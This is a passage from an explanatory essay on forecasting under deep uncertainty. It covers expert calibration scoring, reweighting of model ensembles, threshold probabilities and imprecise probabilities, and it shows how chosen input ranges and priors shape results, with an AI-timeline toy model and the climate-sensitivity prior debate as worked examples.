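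The analyst then scores each expert's accuracy. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below an expert's 5th percentile, 45% between that and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. To measure the mismatch over n questions, the analyst computes

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of true values that should fall in each of the four intervals and sᵢ is the share that did. A standard statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) converts this number into the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the accuracy score. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and five true values fall in each interval, so that half of them lie outside the expert's 90% intervals. The formula gives 20.4, and an accurate expert would do so badly only about once in 7,000 times.

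A second score, for *informativeness*, rewards narrow distributions, since an expert could otherwise score well with distributions too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can set the weight to zero for anyone below a minimum accuracy. Accuracy usually affects the weight more than informativeness does, because it varies much more. In a panel of 13 information security specialists that Cooke describes, the best expert's 90% intervals contained nine of ten true values, for an accuracy score of 0.31. The worst expert's intervals contained one, for a score of 0.00000005.

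Finally, the analyst pools the experts by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) warns against averaging the percentiles instead. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In a real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200.

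The choice of weights can matter a great deal. For Greenland's contribution to sea level, pooling expert judgments with equal weights gave a 95th percentile of about 80 cm, while weighting experts by performance gave about 30 cm. Savage's axioms do not determine which weights to use. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compare the method to a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but does not follow from them.

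Scoring rules also differ in what they reward. Nane and Cooke imagine two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first one's probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. The second gives chances of 5% to 45% on half the days, but it rains on only 1% of those days. On the other half, the second gives chances of 55% to 95%, and it rains on 99% of them. The second forecaster does nearly twice as well on the popular Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A farmer might sensibly prefer the second forecaster, but an analyst who fed that forecaster's probabilities into a model would get the wrong odds.

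### How often 90% intervals contain the truth

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. They compared information technology professionals with university students on questions about the IT industry and the students' university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower.

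Specialists in formal panels also give intervals that miss the true value too often, though some do well. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) analysed about 5,000 expert 90% intervals and found that overconfidence varied significantly between studies, experts and questions. For a 2018 panel on ice sheets, Nane and Cooke list where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. Between 54% and 60% of the 320 intervals from 20 experts contained the true value, a range that arises because the listed figures are rounded and leave some cases on the boundary. The best expert's intervals contained at least 14 of 16 true values, and the worst expert's contained at most four.

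The most recent large analysis, *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025), examined 6,864 estimates by 530 experts in 49 studies. Only 27% of the experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics. With four other tests, the share ranged from 17% to 62%, but the most lenient tests are relatively insensitive to the ends of a distribution, where overconfidence shows up.

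Pools do much better than the individual experts in them. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, applied the 0.05 threshold to pools from the same 49 studies. Equally weighted pools failed in two studies and performance-weighted pools in three, while averages of the experts' percentiles failed in 28. Passing does not prove high accuracy, because a test with about ten questions can detect only large errors.

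Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each panel's calibration questions and scored the pools on the rest. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. Its pools were slightly less accurate than the equally weighted ones but considerably more informative. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) adds that larger and more diverse panels improve accuracy when experts give distributions, but make the result worse when an analyst averages single best guesses.

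This evidence supports Lempert and colleagues' complaint that experts underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. A distribution taken from one untested expert will usually be too narrow. But exploratory modellers often get their plausible ranges from experts too, and an expert whose 90% intervals miss half the time may also set the ends of a range too close together. An analyst can check how often an expert's past ranges contained the true value, but can't tell how often they should have unless the expert stated a probability.

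### Questions without feedback

An exploratory modeller can accept these results and still doubt that they apply to deep uncertainty. Calibration questions need known answers, so they come from parts of a field where somebody takes measurements, such as counts of contaminated beef samples. An expert who is good at estimating those quantities may be poor at estimating the effects of a technology that does not exist yet.

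Cooke and colleagues partly concede this. They write that if experts scored differently because of something peculiar to the calibration session, the results might not extend to the quantities of interest. They therefore tested whether the differences were luck. For each of 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times, which created imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Skill therefore carries over from one calibration question to another, but the test cannot show that it carries over to a different kind of question.

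Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of expert matters. In *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, Lin and Wang found that experts differed from one another less than questions did, and concluded that screening experts with calibration questions may bring little benefit. Using 40 larger panels, Cooke found in 2025 that the question mattered more for whether experts guessed too high or too low, but the expert mattered more for whether the 90% intervals contained the true value.

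Only later events could settle the matter, and such tests are rare. In a few studies, analysts eventually learned the true values of the quantities they had wanted to forecast, but Cooke notes that most of these values become known too late to help with the decision.

A bad score is still useful, because experts whose intervals usually miss measurable quantities deserve little trust on quantities that nobody can measure. A good score is weaker evidence, and it becomes weaker as the new question differs more from the old ones. In the timeline model, experts can check their estimates of g against the growth in effective compute every year, but nobody can check an estimate of D until the milestone arrives. A panel could therefore have an excellent record on g and an untested distribution for D.

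## The middle view: sample evenly, then apply several sets of weights

An analyst who has a tested distribution for g but only an untested one for D can run the model before deciding what to believe about D. The analyst samples both plausible ranges evenly, finds which combinations of g and D lead to bad outcomes, and then asks how likely those combinations are. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) describes several planning methods that work in this order, including RDM.

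Doss-Gollin and Keller (2023), in *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management*, want analysts to express their beliefs as probability distributions, apply several of these to the same model runs, and show the decision maker how the answer changes with each one. They don't expect experts and stakeholders to agree on one distribution, or treat any of them as fact.

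### Reweighting finished runs

*Reweighting* means giving finished runs unequal weights so that they stand for a distribution other than the one they were drawn from. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, use a version that Beckman and McKay proposed in 1987. A run with inputs x gets the weight

w(x) = f(x)/h(x),

where h is the density from which the analyst sampled and f is the density that expresses the belief. If someone thinks a region is twice as likely as its share of the runs, each run there counts double.

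In the timeline model, suppose an expert puts 80% probability on the lower half of the range of D, from 2 to 7, and considers the values within each half equally likely. Even sampling put 50% of the runs in that half. Each run in the lower half therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each run in the upper half gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To estimate the chance of an early milestone, the analyst adds up the weights of the runs that reach it within five years and divides by the total weight of all runs.

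With D in the lower half, 73% of runs are early. With D in the upper half, only 12% are. Even sampling averages the two, which gives the 42.5% found earlier. The expert's belief gives

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.608,

or about 61%. A second expert who puts 80% on the upper half would get about 24%. Neither answer requires another run of the model.

The small ensemble of seven runs shows the arithmetic and how rough its result can be. Runs 3, 4 and 5 have a D below 7 and are also the three early runs. Under the first expert's belief, their weights total 4.8 and those of the other four total 1.6, so the early share is 4.8/6.4 = 75%, well above the correct 61%.

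Weights can also express a belief that two inputs are related. Suppose an expert has no view about either input alone but is 80% sure that a D in the lower half of its range goes with a g in the upper half, and a D in the upper half with a g in the lower half. Runs that fit this pattern get a weight of 1.6 and the others get 0.4, which raises the early share from 42.5% to 47%. If the expert believes the opposite, that short distances go with slow progress, the early share falls to 38%.

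If the analyst doubles the number of runs with fast growth, the raw count changes but the weighted share stays the same, apart from sampling noise. Doubling those runs also doubles h in that region, which halves the weight of each run there. The weighted share depends on a stated belief, and where the runs are placed affects only the precision of the estimate.

The idea is older than RDM. In *Multiplex Sampling*, Evans (1963) considered how to study several distributions with a single set of weighted observations, and already called the weighting techniques standard. Evans looked for the sampling distribution that would best serve all the distributions of interest, which need not be even. Engineers know the same formula as *importance sampling*. They start with a known input distribution f and look for a sampling distribution h that puts more runs where they matter, such as near a failure.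 Ciullo and colleagues point out that reweighting an exploratory ensemble reverses this, because h is known and f is in doubt.

If the model takes a fraction of a second to run, as the timeline model does, the analyst can draw a new sample for each belief. Reweighting is most useful when each run takes hours, or when many people want to try their own beliefs on the same results.

### How many runs are left

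Unequal weights waste runs. If a few runs carry most of the weight, the estimate depends mainly on those few, however large the ensemble is. The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted runs would give about the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example with D, half the runs have a weight of 1.6 and half have 0.4. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.36, so the effective sample size is 1/1.36, or about 74%, of the number of runs. An ensemble of 10,000 runs then has an effective size of about 7,400, which is a small loss.

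The loss of precision from weighting multiplies with each further input. Suppose a model has ten independent inputs and an expert is 90% sure that each one lies in the middle half of its range. For one input, the weights are 1.8 inside the middle half and 0.2 outside, and the average squared weight is 1.64. For all ten, the average is 1.64 to the tenth power, or about 141, so 10,000 weighted runs give only about as much precision as 70 equally weighted ones. About ten of the 10,000 runs have every input in its middle half, and they carry roughly 35% of the total weight. An estimated share near 40% would then have a standard error of about six percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 equally weighted runs.

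With 30 inputs, as in Robalino and Lempert's model of carbon taxes, holding the same kind of belief about each input would leave about one effective run in every 2.8 million. An even sample across 30 inputs is so thin that it is nearly useless for applying the expert's weights, even though none of the 30 beliefs is extreme.

Analysts can often avoid the worst of this by weighting only the inputs that affect the result. Three of the six uncertain inputs explained the failures of the Inland Empire water plan. With beliefs of the same strength about only those three, the plan's 200 runs would be about as informative as 45 equally weighted runs, which is enough for a rough estimate. Once analysts know what people believe, they could get a better estimate by drawing a second sample closer to those beliefs.

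Weighting cannot account for values outside the sampled ranges, because there are no runs there to weight. For example, an expert might give a 10% chance to a D above 12, where the ensemble has no runs. If the analyst applies the rest of the expert's distribution and rescales the weights to add up to 100%, the sampled values get more probability than the expert gave them. The mistake is easy to see in the timeline model, because no pace in the plausible range brings an early milestone if D is above 10. An expert who otherwise has no preference among the values should put the chance of an early milestone at 0.9 × 42.5%, or about 38%, but the rescaled weights would still give 42.5%. In a complicated model, nobody would know what happens above 12 without running the model there.

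This is a reason to make the plausible ranges wide enough to cover everyone's beliefs, but wide ranges waste runs. If each of ten ranges is twice as wide as it needs to be, only about one run in 1,000 falls inside the region the expert considers possible.

### Threshold probability

After finding the conditions in which a strategy fails, an analyst can calculate how likely those conditions would have to be for another strategy to be the better choice. This *threshold probability* was 10% for the council's sea wall.

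Suppose a faster alternative to the government's five-year programme would be ready within a year but cost $45 million more. If the milestone arrives within five years, the standard programme will be too late and the country will lose $100 million. As with the sea wall, the threshold is the extra cost divided by the loss it prevents, so a government minimising expected cost should choose the faster programme if the milestone is more than 45% likely to arrive within five years.

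The same threshold follows from the two regrets. If the milestone is late, the faster programme has wasted $45 million. If it is early, the standard programme has cost $55 million more than the faster one would have. In general,

threshold probability = regret of switching needlessly / (regret of switching needlessly + regret of failing to switch),

which here is 45/(45 + 55), or 45%.

The first expert, at 61%, should prefer the faster programme, and the second, at 24%, the standard one. The analyst can also express the threshold in terms of D. If q is the probability that D is in the lower half of its range, the chance of an early milestone is 0.12 + 0.61q, which exceeds 45% when q is above about 54%. The two experts can therefore focus on whether D is more likely than not to be below 7 and ignore most of their other disagreements about it.

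A single threshold is enough only if losses are about the same throughout the failing region. If the country loses far more when the milestone arrives after one year than after four, the threshold depends on the average loss, which depends on how likely the earliest dates are. The analyst then also needs weights inside the failing region.

Thresholds also make it easier for people to pick probabilities that suit their positions, as Lempert and colleagues feared people would. Someone who has seen that the answer changes at 54% can report a probability on the side that gives the answer they want. One remedy is to ask people for their beliefs before showing them the thresholds. But it may not be clear which beliefs to ask about until someone has explored the model, so at least the analyst has to see some results first.

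### Raising a house above the floods

Doss-Gollin and Keller tested several sets of weights on a hypothetical house in Norfolk, Virginia. The house is worth $200,000, should last 70 years and sits one foot below the reference level in US flood rules, which is typically the height of a 100-year flood. The owner can leave it alone or raise it by up to 12 feet. Raising a house has a large fixed cost, so the first foot is very expensive and each further foot adds much less.

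The study treated the two causes of flooding differently. For storm surges, it fitted an ordinary probability distribution to tide gauge records from 1928 to 2021. For the average sea level, it combined four physical models with four greenhouse gas pathways, which gave 16 scenarios with no agreed probabilities. The cheapest choice over the life of the house was to raise it by six feet in the most pessimistic scenario and to do nothing in the most optimistic one.

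To weight the simulated futures, they reduced each one to a single number, the rise in sea level from 2022 to 2100, and sorted them by it. They then gave each future a weight equal to the probability, under a given belief, of the interval around it, which extends halfway to each neighbour. In the seven-run timeline ensemble, the run with D = 5.9 has neighbours at 4.4 and 7.2, so its weight would be the probability that D lies between 5.15 and 6.55, which is about 22% for the first expert.

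This procedure doesn't require the analyst to know h, so it also works when an ensemble deliberately covers some regions more densely than others. Using one number per future also prevents the collapse in effective sample size that comes with weighting many inputs separately. However, a single number leaves out some detail. Two futures can have the same sea level in 2100 even if the water rose much sooner in one of them, which would do more damage to the house.

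Doss-Gollin and Keller applied three beliefs, which they made up for illustration:

| Belief | Median rise by 2100 | 95% interval | Benefit per dollar spent on raising the house about six feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.7 ft | 0.1–2.6 ft | $0.70 |
| Uncertain | 1.8 ft | 0.2–6.4 ft | about $1 |
| Rapid | 4.0 ft | 1.1–10.0 ft | $1.25 |

Raising the house by about six feet costs $146,000, or 73% of its value. That is a bad investment under the slow belief, a good one under the rapid belief and roughly break-even under the middle one. Raising it by only a few feet is a poor choice under all three beliefs, because the owner would pay the fixed cost for little protection. Doss-Gollin and Keller would advise the owner to raise the house by four to six feet or not at all.

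Applying the weights therefore ruled out many of the options but left two. Raising the house costs the same under the slow and rapid beliefs, so an owner unsure which to hold can take a weighted average of the benefits under each. That average exceeds the cost if the owner gives the rapid belief a little more than half the weight.

The weights also show what each belief assumes. The rapid belief relies mostly on one model of fast ice loss and especially on the highest emissions pathway, which some researchers consider unlikely under current policy. The slow belief relies heavily on the lowest pathway, which they also consider unlikely. Doss-Gollin and Keller compare their beliefs with five projections from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which run from 1.9 to 6.9 feet. The slow belief gives less than a 25% chance of reaching even the lowest projection, so a homeowner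 who trusts the agency has reason to discount that belief. The homeowner could not check the assumptions or compare the projections if the analyst had reported only the range of possible costs.

The example makes important simplifications. A person has to assign probabilities to sea levels directly, although the rise depends on future emissions, the carbon cycle and how ice sheets behave. The example also leaves out the option of waiting a few years to see how fast the water rises, which might be better than either of the remaining choices.

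### Beliefs built from other models

Beliefs can also come from data and climate models. Shortridge and Zaitchik did this in 2018 for water projects planned in the Lake Tana region of Ethiopia, where climate models disagree about future rainfall. According to Ciullo and colleagues, Shortridge and Zaitchik first used RDM to find the critical conditions, then built a statistical model from climate projections to estimate how probable those conditions were. Because the projections played no part in the search for failures, the analysts could not miss a failure merely because the climate models made it seem unlikely.

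Taner (2017), in *Decision Analytical Methods for Robust Water Infrastructure Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, followed a similar order for the planned Mwache Dam near Mombasa, Kenya. Taner tested four reservoir sizes, from 80 to 140 million cubic metres, in 1,000 futures that varied the climate, water demand, sediment, water prices and the discount rate. A reservoir was reliable enough in a future if it met at least 95% of water demand. It passed an economic test if its net present value was within $10 million of the best size's in that future.

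Taner then weighted the futures with a *Bayesian network*, a set of probability distributions in which the distribution of one quantity can depend on the values of others. For example, people were likely to use more water if the economy grew or the climate warmed, and less if the price rose. The information for the network came from 65 climate model runs, stakeholders and expert judgment.

With equal weights, the largest reservoir was reliable enough in 70% of the futures. With the network's weights, its score rose to 92%, because most of its failures happened in futures with much less rain than today, which were improbable according to the climate models. The new weights did not change how the four sizes ranked on either test. The largest was still the most reliable and the smallest was still the best economically. But the economic scores moved closer together, from a range of about 0.2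 to 0.8 with equal weights to about 0.4 to 0.6 with the network's weights, which strengthened the case for a larger reservoir. Planners could gain up to 0.3 on reliability by giving up about 0.1 on the economic score.

The published article, Taner, Ray and Brown (2019), *Incorporating Multidimensional Probabilistic Information Into Robustness-Based Water Systems Planning*, describes the effect on the economic results differently. It reports that the beliefs helped distinguish the four designs, mainly by magnifying the differences between their net present values. In both accounts, weights can alter a comparison by changing the size of the trade-offs.

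The 92% is only as reliable as the climate models behind it. In another chapter, Taner warns that climate projections cluster partly because the models resemble one another, and that counting each projection equally turns this clustering into a probability distribution. If the models share an error about rainfall in coastal Kenya, the weights will hide failures that sampling evenly found. Taner compared equal weights with only one informed set. A second set that gave dry futures more weight would have tested how much the 92% depends on those projections, and it would have needed almost no extra computation because the 1,000 runs were already finished. Ciullo and colleagues make this kind of test routine. In a flood study of Italy's Po River, they reweighted one ensemble under many different distributions.

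### Imprecise probabilities

Someone who finds several beliefs about D reasonable can use *imprecise probabilities* to keep a set of distributions instead of choosing one. For example, they might keep every distribution that puts between 20% and 80% of the probability on the lower half of D's range, with even spreads otherwise. The probability of an early milestone then ranges from 24% to 61%. *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) notes that climate researchers have used a related technique based on belief functions.

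Imprecise probabilities can account for the common pattern of choices in Ellsberg's urn, which no single probability fits. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Suppose a person judges every bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. Red has a one-third chance and black might have none, so the person bets on red. "Black or yellow" always has a two-thirds chance, while "red or yellow" might have only one third, so the person chooses "black or yellow".

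The main difficulty is that an interval often doesn't settle a decision. If one strategy has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set, the choice is easy. Taner looked for such strategies, called "belief dominant", in a study of dams and irrigation in the Niger River Basin. But in the timeline example, the interval contains the 45% threshold. The faster programme costs an extra $45 million, and the expected loss from the standard programme ranges from $24 million to $61 million, so the better choice depends on which distribution in the set is used.

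The government then needs a further rule to choose between the programmes, and two reasonable rules give different answers even with the same model, runs and set of beliefs. One rule is to pick the option whose worst expected cost is lowest. That cost is $61 million for the standard programme and $45 million for the faster one, so this rule selects the faster one. Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much more an option is expected to cost than the better one. The standard programme's expected cost could be up to $16 million higher than the faster one's, while the faster programme's could be up to $21 million higher than the standard one's, so this rule selects the standard programme.

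Economists face this choice whenever climate models recommend different policies. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) lists both rules as tools for such cases and cites a study that worked out separate climate policies for each. Banks could use minimax regret for lending too, according to *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity* (2026), which compares each set of loans with the one a bank would have chosen with hindsight. The rule doesn't require scenario probabilities, but the bank has to care most about its largest regret, even if it comes from a scenario that nobody expects.

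Averaging the two experts' distributions with equal weight would bring the chance of an early milestone back to 42.5%, just below the threshold, so the government would choose the standard programme. A forecaster may suggest doing this, but equal weighting is itself a judgment about which expert to believe, and the person in this example holds a set of distributions because they are unwilling to make that judgment.

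Somebody also has to decide how large the set is. If it contained every possible distribution over the range of D, the chance of an early milestone could be anything from zero to 100%, and the distributions would add no information beyond the range itself. If it contained only distributions that put between 40% and 50% probability on the lower half of D, that chance would be between about 36% and 43%. The standard programme would then be cheaper under every distribution in the set, and the government would not need a further rule. To justify the narrower set, though, it would have to explain why nobody should put more than 50% on the lower half of D.

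## Whether the choice of range and scale acts as a hidden weight

An analyst who samples evenly doesn't have to defend a distribution, or even a set of them. But the ranges, the scales and how the inputs are paired still determine what share of the runs has each outcome.

Each run of the timeline model is a point in a rectangle, with D along one side and g along the other. The rectangle is 10 wide and 1.5 tall, so its area is 15. The milestone arrives within five years wherever D is at most 5g. That region is 4.25 wide on average and 1.5 tall, which gives it an area of 6.375. If the runs cover the rectangle evenly, the early share is the ratio of the two areas, 6.375/15 = 42.5%. With more inputs the rectangle becomes a box with more dimensions, but the rule is the same:

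share of runs with an outcome = volume of the region that produces it / volume of the whole box.

The model determines which combinations of inputs produce the outcome, but the share of sampled combinations that do so depends on how wide a range the analyst chooses for each input.

### Redrawing the box

Suppose a second analyst thinks D could be as high as 22. All the added runs are late, because no pace in the plausible range covers more than 10 orders of magnitude in five years. The early region keeps its area of 6.375 while the rectangle doubles to 30, so the early share falls to 21%. If the first analyst had stopped at 10 instead of 12, the share would have been 53%. The two analysts report very different shares even though neither has made a claim about likelihood. A modeller makes the same kind of choice when setting a range for the returns to software research in a model of AI takeoff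 (how fast AI improves after some milestone).

The scale matters too. An analyst could measure the pace in years per order of magnitude, 1/g, instead of orders of magnitude per year, g. Both run from 0.5 to 2 and cover the same paces. But sampling evenly over 1/g instead of g cuts the share of runs with a pace of at least one order of magnitude a year from two thirds to one third, and the early share drops to 26%.

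Switching scales is therefore a form of reweighting. An analyst could convert runs spread evenly over g into the equivalent of an even spread over 1/g by weighting each run by 1/g². A run at the slowest pace would then count 16 times as much as a run at the fastest.

A log-uniform distribution for g lies between the two and puts half the runs on each side of one order of magnitude a year. D is already on a log scale. An analyst who instead sampled the amount of compute evenly between 100 and a trillion times today's level would find an early milestone in only about one run in 1,700. Few analysts would sample compute that way, but the example shows that measuring the distance in orders of magnitude is itself a choice with a large effect.

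Finally, the analyst has to decide how to pair the inputs. In the last two rows of the table, u is D's position in its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and g either rises or falls as u increases.

| How the analyst places the runs | Calculation | Early share |
|---|---|---|
| D evenly from 2 to 12, g evenly from 0.5 to 2, independent | 6.375/15 | 42.5% |
| Top of D raised to 22 | 6.375/30 | 21% |
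| 1/g sampled evenly | (5 ln 4 − 3)/15 | 26% |
| g log-uniform | (5 × 1.5/ln 4 − 2)/10 | 34% |
| D and g both log-uniform | ln 2.5/ln 6 | 51% |
| Compute sampled evenly instead of D | average of 10^(5g), divided by 10^12 | 0.06% |
| g rises in step with D | 2 + 10u ≤ 2.5 + 7.5u, so u ≤ 0.2 | 20% |
| g falls in step with D | 2 + 10u ≤ 10 − 7.5u, so u ≤ 0.457 | 46% |

The third row comes from averaging (5/y − 2)/10 over values of y = 1/g from 0.5 to 2. The fourth uses the average of g under a log-uniform distribution, which is 1.5/ln 4, or about 1.08. In the fifth, the chance that D is at most 5g is ln(5g/2)/ln 6. This averages to ln 2.5/ln 6 because the range of g is symmetrical around 1 on a log scale, so the average of ln g is zero.

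Some ways of pairing the inputs give more extreme results than making them rise or fall in step. If D is spread evenly from 2 to 12, the early share can be as low as 5% or as high as 80%, because a D below 2.5 is always early and a D above 10 is always late. To reach 80%, the analyst pairs each D up to 10 with a g that is further along its own range by a fifth of that range. Each input is still spread evenly, so a reader who saw only the two ranges would not notice the pairing.

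### The principle of indifference

Someone who takes the 42.5% as a neutral summary of ignorance is relying on an old rule that the economist John Maynard Keynes named the *principle of indifference* in 1921. Under this rule, if you have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, you give them equal probabilities. The rule works well for a die, whose six faces differ only in their markings. It can give conflicting probabilities for quantities that vary continuously, because they can be divided into equal possibilities in more than one way.

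The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known example in the 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the chance that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. Treating all edge lengths as equally likely gives 1/2. But each face has an area of up to 4 square centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm edge has faces of 1 square centimetre, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. Volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, so treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8. A person who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one of these answers.

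The physicist E. T. Jaynes had proposed a solution in 1973, while discussing an older puzzle about a line drawn at random across a circle. The puzzle is to find the chance that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside it. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on which feature of the line the solver spreads evenly. Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so a correct answer should stay the same if the circle is slightly larger or further left, and only 1/2 does. He also tossed straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, and the results fitted this answer.

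The same reasoning leads to a log-uniform distribution for a quantity whose unit is arbitrary. If cubes have edges between 0.5 and 2 cm, a log-uniform distribution gives a 1/2 chance of an edge below 1 cm, whether you start from edges, areas or volumes. But van Fraassen's factory has no smallest cube, and a log-uniform distribution can't extend down to zero, so somebody has to choose a smallest size. If it is 0.01 cm, the chance of an edge below 1 cm rises to 87%. Jaynes's method can settle the scale in such cases, but the range still affects the answer.

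In the timeline model, the method resolves the conflict between g and 1/g. If one is log-uniform, so is the other, and the early share is 34% either way. The method helps less with D. One forecaster may reason that the unit of computing power is arbitrary, so the total compute needed should be log-uniform. D is then uniform, and the early share stays at 34%. Another may reason that counting in factors of ten rather than doublings is arbitrary. Switching between them multiplies every D by the same constant, so D itself should be log-uniform, which gives an early share of 51%.

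Jaynes's approach works best when the symmetry comes from the physical setup, as when someone tosses straws without aiming. People forecasting AI usually know something about D, which breaks the symmetry.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued about this problem for two decades. They usually define climate sensitivity, S, as the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It depends on the climate feedback parameter λ, which measures how much more heat the Earth sheds for each degree it warms:

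S = F/λ,

where F is the extra heat that the doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 3.7 watts per square metre. This has the same form as T = D/g, so an even spread over λ is an uneven spread over S.

*Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) uses a range of 0.37 to 10 for both S and λ, so the two ranges cover the same climates. If S is uniform over that range, it has a 52% chance of being above 5°C. If λ is uniform, the chance is 4%, because S is above 5°C only when λ is below 0.74. These distributions are *priors*, meaning that someone holds them before looking at the evidence. Annan and Hargreaves write that people have defended the uniform prior on S as a statement of ignorance, but that one could "just as easily (and erroneously)" say the same of a uniform prior on λ.

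*Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed how much this affects estimates based on real data. The 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, reports the results. A uniform prior on S gives a 5–95% range for S of 1.2 to 11.8°C. With the same observations, a uniform prior on the transient climate response, which is the warming by the time carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled, gives a range for S of 1.2 to 5.2°C. The data rule out very low values of S, so the lower limit hardly depends on the prior, but they constrain very high values only weakly.

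The assessment gives a more extreme example. Forster and Gregory used satellite data to estimate λ at 2.3, plus or minus 1.4. Dividing 3.7 by the two ends of that interval gives a sensitivity between 1.0 and 4.1°C, the range they published. When the IPCC restated the result with a uniform prior on S, the range became 1.2 to 14.2°C.

Frame and colleagues concluded that any probabilistic estimate of climate sensitivity depends heavily on the investigators' prior assumptions. They proposed removing this arbitrariness by making the prior uniform in the quantity being forecast. The IPCC largely followed this proposal when it compared studies, but noted in the same assessment that a uniform prior still requires experts to set a range and generally gives more weight to high sensitivities than an expert's own distribution would.

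James Annan objected that the proposal gives one proposition two probabilities. In *comment on frame et al* (2006), Annan imagines measuring a positive quantity X as 2, plus or minus 0.5. With a uniform prior on X, the chance that X is above 3 is 2.3%. With a uniform prior on X⁴, the chance that X⁴ is above 81, which is true exactly when X is above 3, is 7.8%. Annan adds that a uniform prior expresses a definite belief, for example that X is ten times as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 2.5 and 3.5. *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) quotes a later paper by Annan and Hargreaves, who argue that the uniform prior has "unacceptable properties" and that reasonable assumptions put the upper 95% limit close to 4°C.

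Nic Lewis wanted to use a *noninformative* prior, which is designed to affect the result as little as possible compared with the data. It puts more weight where a small change in the unknown quantity would change the observations a lot. In *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, Lewis (2014) reanalysed the 2005 study and found that the uniform prior gave a median almost 50% higher than a noninformative prior did, and a 95% limit nearly three times as high. Lewis also found a technical error in the study. In the resulting correction, Frame, Booth and colleagues raised their upper limit under a uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C, but maintained that their central conclusion about prior assumptions stood.

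Lewis's prior is an odd description of anyone's beliefs. Its value at a sensitivity (S) of 5°C and a middling rate of ocean mixing is less than a hundredth of its peak. Annan and Hargreaves reject this approach because it rules out possibilities just because the observations are uninformative about them. They offer a third prior with the same mathematical form for S and λ, but they still had to choose its scale, and the one they chose gives S a 50% chance of being above 5°C.

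More evidence has since made the choice less important. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined the physics of individual feedbacks with the record of recent warming and evidence from ancient climates. The 66% range for climate sensitivity, S, was 2.6 to 3.9°C with uniform priors on six feedbacks, and 2.8 to 4.5°C with a uniform prior on S. Without the evidence about individual feedbacks, the choice mattered more, and the upper end of the 90% range was 5.2°C with one prior and 6.9°C with the other.

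An analyst can't spread both the inputs and the output of a model evenly. Sherwood and colleagues obtained the uniform prior on S by reweighting their first sample. S is spread evenly only if the feedbacks tend to cancel out, so the weights created a correlation of −0.83 between each feedback and the sum of the other five. Learning that one feedback was strong would then be evidence that the others were weak, and the team knew of no physical reason to assume so.

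Two members of that group, Marvel and Webb, later concluded in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025) that subjective choices of this kind are unavoidable, and they recommend asking many experts to state their priors openly. They also show what can happen without expert knowledge, using a model with a second unknown that describes how feedbacks change as the planet cools or warms. With uniform priors on both unknowns and evidence from the last ice age, the probability that adding carbon dioxide cools the planet is higher than most scientists would believe.

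Climate scientists could reduce the effect of the prior by adding data, but adding runs to an exploratory ensemble doesn't reduce the effect of the chosen ranges and scales. A million runs of the timeline model would estimate the 42.5% more precisely but bring it no closer to the true chance of an early milestone. Analysts can discard runs that conflict with observations, as Robalino and Lempert did, but the remaining runs still come from the ranges the analysts chose.

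### Boxes with many inputs

The effect of the box grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, as in the reweighting example, only about 0.1% of runs have every value in the middle half of its range, and 89% have at least one value in the top or bottom tenth of its range. With 30 inputs, nearly all runs have at least one such extreme value.

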